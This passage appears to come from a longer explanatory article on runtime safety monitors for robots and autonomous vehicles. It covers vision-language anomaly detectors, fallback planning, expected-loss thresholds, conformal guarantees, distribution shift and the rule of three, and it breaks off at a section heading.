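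Failure predictors can also fail on inputs unlike the data used to build them. Two versions of FIPER's thresholds have a guaranteed limit on false alarms, which the researchers set between 1% and 10%, but the guarantee holds only for runs in familiar conditions. When the test included changed objects, these versions flagged 13% and 16% of successful runs.

ActProbe's performance dropped much more when Huang and colleagues moved it from simulation to a real humanoid robot without retraining it or resetting its threshold. They counted a trial as correct if ActProbe raised an alarm before a failure or raised none during a success. It was correct in 6 of 12 attempts to pick up a toy pear and 5 of 12 attempts to pick up a milk carton, about as often as a coin toss would be. The two rival detectors did worse, with between 0 and 3 correct out of 12.

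## Asking a vision-language model whether a scene is dangerous

Failure predictors learn from a system's own task, so they have little basis for judging a scene that resembles nothing in their data. A *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images or video with text and answers in text, learns from huge collections of pictures and writing. These cover fires, chemical spills and fallen loads that a single fleet may never record. A delivery drone may never have encountered a burning roof, but a VLM can use general knowledge to work out that the drone shouldn't land on one. Engineers can therefore show the model a new scene and ask whether it is dangerous.

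General knowledge also helps with familiar objects in misleading places. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a stop sign on a billboard and traffic lights on the back of a lorry. A detector that looks for unfamiliar objects may miss these, because signs, lights and lorries are all common on roads and only their combination is odd.

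### A slow model beside a fast controller

The main obstacle is speed. A drone's controller corrects its flight many times a second, but a large model may need several seconds to answer. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, split the work between a small model and a large one:

1. Before the flight, a small language model turns descriptions of ordinary scenes into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar when the descriptions have similar meanings.
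2. During the flight, software describes what the camera shows, and the small model compares the new embedding with the stored ones. If none is similar, the novelty score is high.
3. When the score exceeds a threshold, a large language model reads the description and decides whether the drone can carry on or should use one of several fallbacks, such as landing elsewhere.
4. Until the answer arrives, the controller keeps all of those fallbacks within reach.

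For the last step, the controller plans a route to each fallback and makes the routes identical at the start. If the large model needs at most *K* time steps to answer, then for any two fallbacks *i* and *j*,

command at step *k* on route *i* = command at step *k* on route *j*, for every *k* up to *K*

The drone can follow the shared part without committing to any one fallback. It usually slows down, which gives the large model time to answer.

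In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback that the model chose. A planner that ignored the delay managed this in 23% of cases, and one that planned a fallback only after detecting the danger did so in 15%. These figures don't measure whether the model's decision was right. The simulation allowed only 1.5 seconds for an answer, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the answer comes late. When the researchers timed GPT-4 reasoning step by step, it took 18.9 seconds on average.

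They tested the decisions separately, using written descriptions of unusual scenes an air taxi might encounter. For example, a plane on a known flight path was harmless, but a fighter jet was a reason to use a fallback.

| Model | Dangerous anomalies caught | Harmless anomalies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% |
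| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% |

These models are old, but the best one dismissed 90% of harmless anomalies, which a novelty score alone can't do. In a test with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground set off the novelty alarm, and the large model correctly let the drone land. When another drone was already on the landing pad, the model chose a different place to land.

However, the large model receives only the scenes that the novelty score flags, so it never checks dangers that look ordinary. The score can also flag far too many harmless scenes. In simulated driving, Sinha and colleagues tried embedding pictures instead of descriptions. When the stored pictures came only from routes without anomalies, the share of normal scenes flagged on other routes rose from 5% to 57%.

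Several newer driving systems also call a large model only when needed. *DRIFT* (2026) notes that most of them still depend on it in complex scenes, where a delay is presumably most dangerous.

### Preparing a fallback before the alarm

A sensible fallback can still be dangerous, as when an instruction to land in a car park could send a drone into a crowd. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that does the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. During normal operation, a vision-language model marks possible landing places in the camera's pictures. Another large model lists general ways the robot could cause or suffer harm, such as "near human" or "high temperature".

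FORTRESS then compares each type of harm with descriptions of scenes known to be safe, again using embeddings. It sets a threshold so that most of the safe descriptions lie further away than the threshold. A new place counts as unsafe if, for any type of harm on the list,

distance between the place's description and the type of harm < threshold for that type

For example, a person and a ladder are each safe, but "person on a ladder" is close to "worker injury", so the robot can keep its distance even if it has never recorded a fall. Unlike a novelty score, which uses only what is familiar, this method also measures how close a scene is to something harmful.

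When a separate monitor raises the alarm, FORTRESS takes about 0.01 seconds to check for danger and 1.3 seconds to plan a route. The large models' answers took about 4 to 16 seconds each, but FORTRESS stored them earlier. If FORTRESS can't find a safe route to one landing place, it tries another.

Ganai and colleagues tested the danger check on scenes that a four-legged robot recorded in a room under construction. The best version caught 82% of the unsafe descriptions and flagged 2% of the safe ones. When the researchers asked the reasoning model o4-mini about each scene directly, it caught all the unsafe ones but flagged 30% of the safe ones.

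FORTRESS's result depended heavily on which model produced the embeddings. Two other models caught only 51% and 59% of the unsafe descriptions, although both had done better than FORTRESS's best model in a test on written driving scenes. Engineers would therefore need some labelled examples of danger from each new setting to choose the right model. They still have to write the general fallback strategies, such as "empty flat roofs", by hand.

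### Mistaking the unusual for the hazardous

A VLM that has learned a great deal about danger can still judge safe scenes to be dangerous. In *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, Choi, Lee and Song (2025) tested this with 100 pairs of generated images, each made up of an emergency and a similar-looking safe scene. They asked the models first whether there was a risk, then what to do about it. The conference version covers 17 models and calls their tendency to find danger in safe scenes an "overreaction problem".

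A choice between "safe" and "dangerous" doesn't reveal whether a model is reacting to a hazard or to something odd. Indukuri and colleagues therefore gave models definitions of hazards and anomalies and asked a question about each for every image. They tried three styles of prompt: instructions alone, four worked examples, and a step-by-step sequence that asked about hazards first, then anomalies.

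The table gives the results for hazards. *Recall* is the share of hazardous images that the model flagged, and *precision* is the share of flagged images that were hazardous.

| Model | Instructions alone (recall / precision) | Four examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 0.94 / 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.61 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.93 / 0.68 | 0.83 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.60 |
| Mistral Large | 0.94 / 0.62 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.97 / 0.66 |
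| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.95 / 0.68 | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.98 / 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.96 / 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 / 0.69 | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.97 / 0.71 |

With step-by-step prompting, the models missed almost no hazards but raised many false alarms. That may be partly because the first step was to look for anything that could cause immediate harm. The researchers balanced the test so that half the images were hazardous. With a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.71, GPT-4.1 therefore flagged about 40% of the images without a hazard. At those rates, if only 1 scene in 100 were hazardous, about 1 alarm in 40 would be correct.

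Indukuri and colleagues also calculated a joint error, the share of wrong answers across all the yes-or-no questions about hazards and anomalies. Gemini 3 Flash with four examples had the lowest, at 0.23. The precision figures don't measure how often the models mistook oddness for danger, because they combine false alarms on odd but harmless images with those on ordinary ones.

The researchers replaced the images with detailed written descriptions to find out whether the problem lay in vision or reasoning. Most scores fell slightly. The researchers suspect the descriptions left out relevant details, so the test didn't show which was responsible.

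Separating the two questions seemed to help. On Choi's images, the prompt with instructions alone was significantly more accurate than the original safe-or-dangerous prompt, even though an anomaly without a hazard counted as safe. The prompt with four examples did poorly on the same images. In one false alarm, a model mistook ketchup on a person for blood.

The study has only about 100 images per category after balancing, and a few non-experts chose the labels. Developers have released stronger models since, but newer studies still find many false alarms.

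*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 481 videos that lead up to an accident and 259 videos with no risk. Each model received the videos in short stretches and had to decide when to warn. In one video, a baby starts climbing the rail of a cot about eight seconds before falling. In another, a car ahead brakes 1.5 seconds before it hits a cyclist.

The strictest measure required a model's first warning to come after the danger became visible and at least a second before the accident, and to identify the right cause. No model met this standard in more than 20% of the risky videos. Models that caught more accidents also raised more false alarms, with a correlation of 0.64. When more sensitive models warned of accidents that others missed, the warnings mostly came too early.

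In home scenes, where dangerous events tend to look unusual, the models caught a moderate share of them with few false alarms. But in driving scenes, where the seconds before a crash look much like any others, they raised alarms indiscriminately. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models react to how much is happening in a scene instead of predicting whether it will lead to harm.

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) traces false alarms on building sites to a similar shortcut. The models rely on which things usually appear together in dangerous scenes, even when the positions of those things in the picture suggest the scene is safe.

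VLMs can also underreact. *MoRAL* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model without extra training recognised only 10.8% of the driving situations that required emergency braking. The paper's own system recognised 47.8%, but it tended to choose more severe actions than necessary.

Ranking situations by consequence also requires judging how severe each one is. In *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), which uses road scenes from Bangladesh, the models all found a hazard in a scene without a major threat but underestimated some severe hazards. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) found that models often missed the relevant object when a household risk was minor. When the risk was fatal, they missed it less often but more often failed to predict what would happen next.

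*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) found that models rarely classified a robot's situation as unsafe once it was, but several gave a warning before a large proportion of the unsafe events. Asking a model whether a situation is becoming unsafe may therefore be more useful than asking whether it already is.

### Judging the car's action

A scene doesn't determine on its own whether an alarm is needed, because the car may already be responding correctly. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, therefore judge the car's action together with the scene. Two of their scenarios show why the same question about danger isn't enough:

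| Scene | The car's action | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A stop sign printed on a billboard | Drives on | Normal |
| A stop sign printed on a billboard | Stops on the motorway | Anomaly: needless reaction |
| A fire hose full of water across the lane | Stops | Normal |
| A fire hose full of water across the lane | Drives over it | Anomaly: ignored hazard |

The monitor first gives the vision-language model 2.5 seconds of video, ending before the car's decisive action, and the model predicts whether a careful driver would continue, slow, stop or wait. The model then receives a short description of how the car moved and uses a fixed rule to compare it with the prediction. Hiding the car's action until after the prediction keeps the model from treating whatever the car did as correct.

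In the billboard example, the model reasoned that a real stop sign would not hang on a billboard over a free-flowing motorway, so the car should continue. The car had instead slowed from about 45 mph to a stop, and the monitor raised an alarm because the expected and actual movements didn't match.

The researchers compared this with showing the same model the whole video and asking for a verdict. They used 235 generated clips, and the car did the wrong thing in 110 of them. *Specificity* is the share of correct actions that the monitor accepted.

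| | One question about the video | Two-stage monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.536 | 0.773 |
| Specificity | 0.928 | 0.880 |
| Wrong actions missed | 51 | 25 |
| False alarms | 9 | 15 |

The two-stage monitor missed half as many wrong actions but raised six more false alarms. It was much better at detecting excessive caution than at detecting danger. When the first stage used a decision time that a person had marked for each clip, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 ignored hazards.

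The monitor can miss a hazard such as the fire hose when the VLM and the car's software make the same mistake. If both classify the hose as harmless debris, the VLM predicts that the car will continue, the car does continue, and the monitor detects no mismatch. The prompt may also have improved the results on the billboard cases, because it included an instruction to distinguish physical hazards from pictures of them. The researchers chose that instruction from more than 30 wordings, using the same clips on which they reported the results.

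The comparison rule also misses cases where a car should have slowed for a hazard but kept its speed, because the rule treats "continue" and "slow" as compatible.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a related monitor that compares the car's planned path with the driving model's explanation of what the car will do. This could catch a mismatch, such as an explanation that describes a stop when the planned path continues, but it would miss the error if both treated the hose as debris.

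### What generated clips can and can't test

Adejumo and colleagues generated their clips with Cosmos 3, an AI video model, which let them show a right and a wrong action for each scenario. They based 42 of their 112 scenarios on documented incidents, but those clips are artificial too.

The generator produced the right and wrong versions separately, so the two may differ in ways unrelated to the car's decision. The car's movements are also only estimates from the video. The 235 clips came from only 15 families of scenario, and one family, which involved a mural, accounted for 21 of the 42 errors in the variant with marked decision times.

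A further experiment shows that testing a model on clips similar to its training clips can be misleading. The researchers gave the model extra training on some clips and tested it on others. It was right 93.6% of the time on new versions of scenarios from training, but only about 73% of the time on new scenarios, which was worse than it did without the extra training. Much of the higher score probably came from recognising the scenario.

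### Fast answers are less reliable

The variant with marked decision times took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a powerful data-centre chip. A car at 45 mph would travel about 940 metres in that time. Adejumo and colleagues tested the method only on finished clips and don't claim it is ready to run in a moving car. The method also compares the expected action with what the car has already done, so to prevent harm, it would have to check the car's plan instead.

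Some of the same researchers had earlier built a much faster monitor, described in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026). Its 7-billion-parameter model gives a one-word answer in about 0.5 seconds, during which a car at the same speed travels about 10 metres. The monitor runs alongside the driving system and is meant to hand control to a fallback when it detects an anomaly.

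They tested it on clips from practice material for the hazard-perception part of the British driving test. It caught 51 of 66 anomalies, a recall of 77.3%, but raised 84 false alarms on 180 normal stretches of video, so only 37.8% of its alarms were correct. The two studies used different models, clips and tasks, so they don't show how much the extra 46 seconds improved accuracy.

Runwal and colleagues set targets of at least 80% precision and 90% recall. They count the precision target as met because the monitor reached 82.8% on still pictures of damaged roads, but in that test it found only 47% of the damage. On video it missed both targets. In their sample prompt, they also ask whether the scene "violates normal driving expectations", which is closer to asking whether it is odd than whether it is harmful.

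Making a model smaller can damage it in ways that a single score doesn't show. When the researchers compressed the numbers inside the model to 4 bits each, its recall on video fell from 77.3% to 10.6%. But its overall accuracy rose from 59.8% to 68.7%, because most of the video was normal and the compressed model seldom raised an alarm.

Extra training can make a small model both fast and accurate, at least at spotting anomalies. Brusnicki and colleagues first asked 32 models whether pictures of traffic were anomalous, without further guidance. GPT-5 caught 77% of the anomalies and Claude Opus 4.1 caught 38%. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on several thousand labelled pictures. It caught 90.8% of the anomalies, was right 93.8% of the time, and took 0.08 seconds per picture. Gemini drafted both the training and the test labels and people corrected them, so the model may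 have learned some of Gemini's tendencies. The model also judges only whether a scene is odd, not whether it is dangerous.

Bad pictures can also change a fast monitor's verdict. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase:

hazard score = best match with a hazardous phrase − best match with a harmless phrase

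The hazardous phrases included "road debris on the street", and the harmless ones included "a clear lane ahead". A positive score counted as a hazard. Richards then degraded 2,000 road pictures in seven ways and checked whether the verdict changed. Motion blur changed it in 24.2% of cases, mostly from hazardous to harmless. Covering part of the picture changed it in 17.8%, mostly from harmless to hazardous. The test measured how stable the verdicts were but couldn't measure their accuracy, because the pictures had no human labels of danger.

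The amount that CLIP's features changed did not reliably predict whether the verdict would change. Compressing a picture could alter the features substantially and leave the hazard score nearly the same, while blurring it sometimes reversed the verdict with only a small change in the features. A novelty score based on those features could therefore miss some cases where the hazard monitor had stopped working.

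## Choosing a response when the danger is uncertain

After a monitor estimates the danger, the system still has to choose a response. If the monitor estimates a 1% chance that an object on the road will cause harm, a self-driving car could carry on, slow down, or stop and ask a human. The best choice depends on how bad the harm would be, how much of it each response would prevent, and what drawbacks each response has.

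### The action with the lowest expected loss

The standard rule is to choose the action with the lowest *expected loss*, meaning the average loss if the same situation came up many times. Let *p* be the chance of harm, *H* its size, *C* the cost of being cautious and *e* the share of the harm that caution prevents. Then

expected loss from continuing = *p* × *H*

expected loss from caution = *C* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × *H*

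and caution is better when

*p* > *C* / (*e* × *H*)

An AI system should act cautiously at a lower probability of harm when the harm would be larger, and only at a higher probability when caution has greater drawbacks or is less effective. For example, if a lorry is about to hit a self-driving car from behind, the car shouldn't brake, even though harm is likely, because braking wouldn't prevent any of it.

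The rule often means acting as if something unlikely were true. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. An engineer who counts a crash as a cost of continuing and also counts avoiding it as a benefit of stopping has counted the same harm twice, which roughly halves the threshold for stopping.

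The rule extends to any number of actions. In this invented example, harm counts as a loss of 1,000. Slowing adds a loss of 0.1 and prevents 80% of the harm, while stopping to ask a human adds a loss of 1 and prevents 98%.

| Action | Expected loss | *p* = 1 in 100,000 | *p* = 1 in 1,000 | *p* = 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,000*p* | **0.01** | 1.00 | 20.00 |
| Slow | 0.1 + 200*p* | 0.10 | **0.30** | 4.10 |
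| Stop and ask | 1 + 20*p* | 1.00 | 1.02 | **1.40** |

Slowing is better than continuing when 800*p* is more than 0.1, which means *p* is above 1 in 8,000. Stopping is better than slowing when 180*p* is more than 0.9, which means *p* is above 1 in 200. Stopping is better than continuing when *p* is above 1 in 980, but slowing is better than both until *p* reaches 1 in 200.

If the harm were a scratched bumper that cost 10 instead of 1,000, and everything else stayed the same, the thresholds would rise to 1 in 80 and 1 in 2. The car would stop for a 1% chance of the serious harm and drive on through a 1% chance of the scratch. A fixed threshold on the chance of harm can't do this. Chance and size may also rise together, as they do when a car goes faster. (*The threshold model revisited*, a paper on medical decisions, treats this as a separate case from the one in which they are independent.)

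The car industry already considers similar factors when it designs parts. Henriksson (2023) explains in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* that engineers using the ISO 26262 standard rate each hazard by its severity, how often it can arise and how controllable it is. The ratings determine how much work they must do to reduce the risk. The ratings aren't enough to decide whether a moving car should brake, because that decision also depends on the downsides of braking.

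### When stopping is dangerous or help is slow

The thresholds depend on where the car is and who is available to help. Here are three changes to the example:

| Situation | Expected loss from stopping | Slow above | Stop above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 + 20*p* | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Motorway, where 1 stop in 500 causes a crash that costs 1,000 | 3 + 20*p* | 1 in 8,000 | about 1 in 62 |
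| Help takes ten minutes longer, at a cost of 0.5 per minute | 6 + 20*p* | 1 in 8,000 | about 1 in 31 |
| Empty car park, where stopping costs no more than slowing | 0.1 + 20*p* | Never | 1 in 9,800 |

In the car park, slowing is never the best choice, because stopping has the same downside and prevents more harm. On the motorway, the car should slow in many situations where it would otherwise have stopped.

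These figures assume that the car is safe while it waits. If a vehicle has to keep moving, and the human's answer comes too late in a quarter of the dangerous cases, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 265*p*, which is higher than the loss from slowing at every value of *p*.

Doctors face much the same choice when they can treat a patient, do nothing or order a test first. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, review attempts to calculate the thresholds for tuberculosis. In one study of patients with HIV, the figures for an unstable hospital patient with possible tuberculosis outside the brain were:

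- below a 0.08% chance of tuberculosis, neither test nor treat
- between 0.08% and 23%, test and follow the result
- above 23%, treat without testing

Outside the middle band, the test isn't accurate enough to change the decision. The same applies to asking a human for help, because the human's answer is in effect an imperfect test. For a stable patient, the middle band ran from 8.2% to 97%, since wrongly withholding treatment would do less damage.

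Thresholds set by feel can be very different from calculated ones. The calculated thresholds for treating one form of tuberculosis without a further test were around 2% to 3%, but most doctors said they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors give more weight to a death caused by needless treatment than to one caused by withholding it. The doctors may be wrong, or the formula may leave out something that matters. A company that sets a car's thresholds similarly has to decide how to weigh harm to a passenger from needless braking against harm to a pedestrian because the car didn't brake.

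### Why many false alarms can be worthwhile

At the threshold for slowing in the first example, 7,999 of every 8,000 slowdowns are unnecessary, but slowing is still the right choice. Randolph Nesse, a researcher in evolutionary medicine, calls this the *smoke detector principle*. People put up with a smoke alarm that reacts to burnt toast because the noise does little harm and a missed fire could kill them. Johnson (2013) notes that engineers deliberately bias smoke alarms towards false alarms, the less harmful error.

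Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the idea to an animal that hears a noise a lion might have made. If fleeing uses 100 calories and the harm from an attack is equivalent to losing 10,000, the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of the times it flees will be false alarms, but that figure applies only to noises with a 1% chance of coming from a lion. Louder noises are more likely to come from lions, so the overall share of false alarms is lower.

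An earlier paper, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, gives a more detailed example. Danger causes a tenth of the noises, and failing to respond to a danger does 1,000 times as much harm as responding. The loudness of harmless and dangerous noises follows two overlapping bell curves, with centres two standard deviations apart. The best policy responds to 99.96% of the dangers, and 89% of its responses are false alarms. If better hearing moves the centres four standard deviations apart, false alarms fall to 65% of responses.

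The principle holds only while false alarms do little harm. Nesse gives the example of towns that ban parking beside fire hydrants, although the chance that firefighters will need a given hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000. Over decades, the lost parking may outweigh the ban's benefit. A defence can also be dangerous itself. Fever helps to fight infection, but a very high fever can cause seizures, so when the right level is uncertain it is better to err on the low side. Hard braking on a busy road is a similar case.

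False alarms can also make later alarms less effective, because people learn to ignore them. Suppose the human helper in the first example has answered so many false alarms that they now wave the car through a third of the real dangers. The expected loss from stopping to ask rises from 1 + 20*p* to about 1 + 347*p*, and slowing is then better than asking, however high the chance of harm. An engineer who counts only the minute lost at each false alarm will set the threshold too low.

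### Calibrated probabilities

The rule needs a value for *p*, and many models produce scores that aren't reliable probabilities. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often harm occurs, so that about 1% of the scenes it rates at 1% end in harm. A model can rank scenes well and still be badly calibrated. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple type of classifier, tends to rank cases correctly but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. If scenes that a model rates at 1% end in harm only 0.1% of the time, the car in the first example will stop when it should only slow.

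Engineers can correct the probabilities by comparing them with recorded outcomes, but this takes a lot of data when harm is rare. To be 95% confident that the risk of harm in a type of scene is below the 1 in 8,000 threshold, they would need about 24,000 independent examples with no harm in any of them.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that can set an alarm threshold without calibrated probabilities. Suppose engineers have 19 recorded situations that turned out to be unsafe, and a score that tends to be higher when there is danger. They set the threshold at the lowest of the 19 scores. If a new unsafe situation comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance that it comes last, and so falls below the threshold, is 1 in 20. More generally, with *M* unsafe examples and the threshold at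 the *k*th lowest score,

chance of missing a new unsafe situation ≤ *k* / (*M* + 1)

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used a method of this kind for a driver warning system. A situation counted as unsafe if another road user would come too close, with the distance weighted by the car's speed and direction. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples from one driving dataset, the share of unsafe situations the system missed stayed within the theoretical limit, and it raised false alarms in well under 1% of safe situations. The researchers estimate that about 30 unsafe examples are enough for a 5% limit on misses. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would take at least 999 examples, which are hard to collect if "unsafe" means an actual injury.

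The guarantee doesn't by itself make the alarm useful, because it limits missed failures but not false alarms. Luo and colleagues also tested the method on a robot that picks up objects. With a good score, the method missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. With random numbers in place of the score, the misses stayed within the limit, but the method raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of successful grasps.

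The guarantee also holds only on average. If a tenth of dangers occur in rain, a system with a 5% miss rate could miss 1% of the dangers in dry weather and 41% of those in rain. Misses can come in clusters, which matters more to a company with a large fleet than to a single driver.

Engineers with no unsafe examples can set the threshold from successful runs instead, as in FIPER and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026). This limits false alarms but not missed dangers, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would also meet the limit.

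Another option is to learn from a person's judgement. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) limits how often the system fails to warn when a human would have. For example, if the limit is 5% and the human would judge 2% of runs unsafe, at most 0.1% of all runs become unsafe without a warning.

### When conditions change

All these guarantees assume that the old examples and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. The guarantee on misses still holds if danger becomes more or less common, because the threshold depends only on the unsafe examples, but it breaks if the dangers start to look different. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists ordinary causes of such a change for a robot, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and operators who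 change how they work.

A threshold set on past data can fail badly when conditions change. Power-grid operators check whether the loss of any one line would overload another. A full calculation for every line is slow, so they use a quick estimate to decide which to skip. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, set a threshold on past data so that at most 15% of the skipped cases would cause an overload. When the load on the grid changed, the share reached 50% to 86% on two of three test grids. On one of them, the share stayed at about 50% or higher even with a threshold that adjusted to recent results. The quick estimate had predicted no overload for 97% of a group of cases that all caused one, and no threshold can separate cases with the same score.

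Manoharan restored the guarantee by running the full calculation on a fresh random sample in each period and resetting the threshold from the results. This kept the overloads within the limit on all three grids and still avoided 29% to 75% of the full calculations. The method works because the full calculation gives the right answer within minutes at most. It would be harder for a car, because a random sample of recent drives would contain almost no harm.

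Thresholds for a car's sensors can fail in the same way. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) studied software that uses LiDAR, a laser sensor, to detect cars. They chose thresholds that limited the share of wrong detections in one condition, then used them unchanged in another. Some thresholds chosen at close range allowed too many wrong detections at long range, and some chosen in clear weather allowed too many in rain. These results treat every frame as independent, but successive frames from one drive are nearly the same. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, they had too little data to show whether any threshold met its limit.

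A threshold that keeps adjusting can meet its error target and hide how uncertain the system is. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested this on a system that answers multiple-choice questions by giving a set of possible answers. After the subject changed to computer science, a fixed threshold left out the right answer 23.6% of the time, against a target of 10%. An adjusting threshold left it out 10.2% of the time, but its sets contained 8.5 of the ten options on average. Someone watching only the error rate would have noticed very little. The method also needs the right answer after each question, and a car that stops for a mattress can't get the equivalent feedback because stopping doesn't show whether it would have crashed.

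### How to judge a ranking

Researchers often judge a danger score by its AUROC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a random harmful situation scores higher than a random harmless one. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't depend on a threshold or on how rare harm is. But an alarm's usefulness depends on both, so AUROC is a poor guide to it.

In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) set thresholds for several robot monitors on familiar tasks and kept them when the objects' appearance changed. In one set of tasks, a monitor still ranked failures above successes well, with an AUROC of 0.848, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, was 0.537, and guessing gives 0.5. Patel and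 Jung likewise found that the AUROC didn't fall in rain, even where the threshold broke its limit.

Rare harm creates another problem that a better threshold doesn't solve. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000,000 situations, of which 10 are harmful, and its staff can check 100 alarms. Ranking A puts all ten harmful situations just below 10,000 harmless ones. Ranking B puts six at the very top and the other four in the middle. If the staff check the 100 highest-ranked situations, they find none of the harmful ones with ranking A and six with ranking B.

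| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Harmful situations in the top 100 | 0 | 6 |
| Alarms needed to catch all ten | about 10,000 | about 500,000 |

With 100 alarms, A catches nothing despite its nearly perfect AUROC. When staff time is limited, the share of harm caught within a fixed number of alarms is therefore a better measure than AUROC. This share should be based on the amount of harm, not the number of cases. If nine situations would each cause 10 units of harm and one would cause 1,000, a score that catches only the nine prevents about 8% of the harm.

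A *cost-weighted error* adds up the cost of the alarms and of the harm that remains. It uses the same losses as the decision rule, so it can also show which response suits a ranking. With the costs from the first example:

| Policy | Cost of responses | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A: stop for the top 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| A: stop for the top 10,010 | 10,010 | 200 | 10,210 |
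| A: slow for the top 10,010 | 1,001 | 2,000 | 3,001 |
| B: stop for the top 100 | 100 | 4,120 | 4,220 |

If the car can only stop and ask, A is worse than no alarm. If the car can slow down instead, slowing down with A works better than stopping with B. About 1 in 1,000 of A's top 10,010 situations is harmful, which is too few to justify stopping but enough to justify slowing down.

A third measure plots *risk* against *coverage*. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among those. A system can lower its risk by accepting fewer inputs, so neither number means much alone. In the street-scene test by Henriksson and colleagues, the best of the three networks had a risk of 28.6% when it accepted half the pixels in the American pictures, almost twice the 15% target. Patel and Jung found that the thresholds that met their limit in new conditions rejected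 most of the correct detections. They counted a frame as free of errors if the software accepted nothing in it, even if it contained real cars.

Henriksson and colleagues point out that rejecting an input doesn't remove the danger, and that the car should proceed with caution. A fair comparison therefore has to include the drawbacks of the car's response to rejected inputs, and the harm that still happens despite that response.

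## What to learn from encounters that ended well

Most alarms are not followed by harm. If a self-driving car slows for a thousand strange objects and hits none of them, there is some reason for it to slow less often, because each uneventful encounter is evidence that the chance of harm is low. But this evidence is weak when the harm is rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has met *n* objects of one kind without harm. If the true rate of harm is *p* and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the highest plausible rate to be the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

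(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an event has not occurred in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

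The rule also means that a fleet needs about 3 × 8,000 = 24,000 harmless encounters of the same kind to show that the chance of serious harm is below 1 in 8,000, the earlier threshold for slowing. It needs only 240 for the scratched bumper, where the threshold was 1 in 80, but 24 million for a harm 1,000 times as bad as the serious one. A system can therefore learn from experience fairly quickly to ignore the risk of small harms, but it will rarely have enough experience to ignore the risk of very large ones.

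A single harmful encounter raises the upper bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the fleet would then need about 38,000 encounters in total.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, did the same calculation for whole cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a report on the study, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. That distance is more than four times Waymo's 61.5 million miles in California. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

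### Is the rule too strict?

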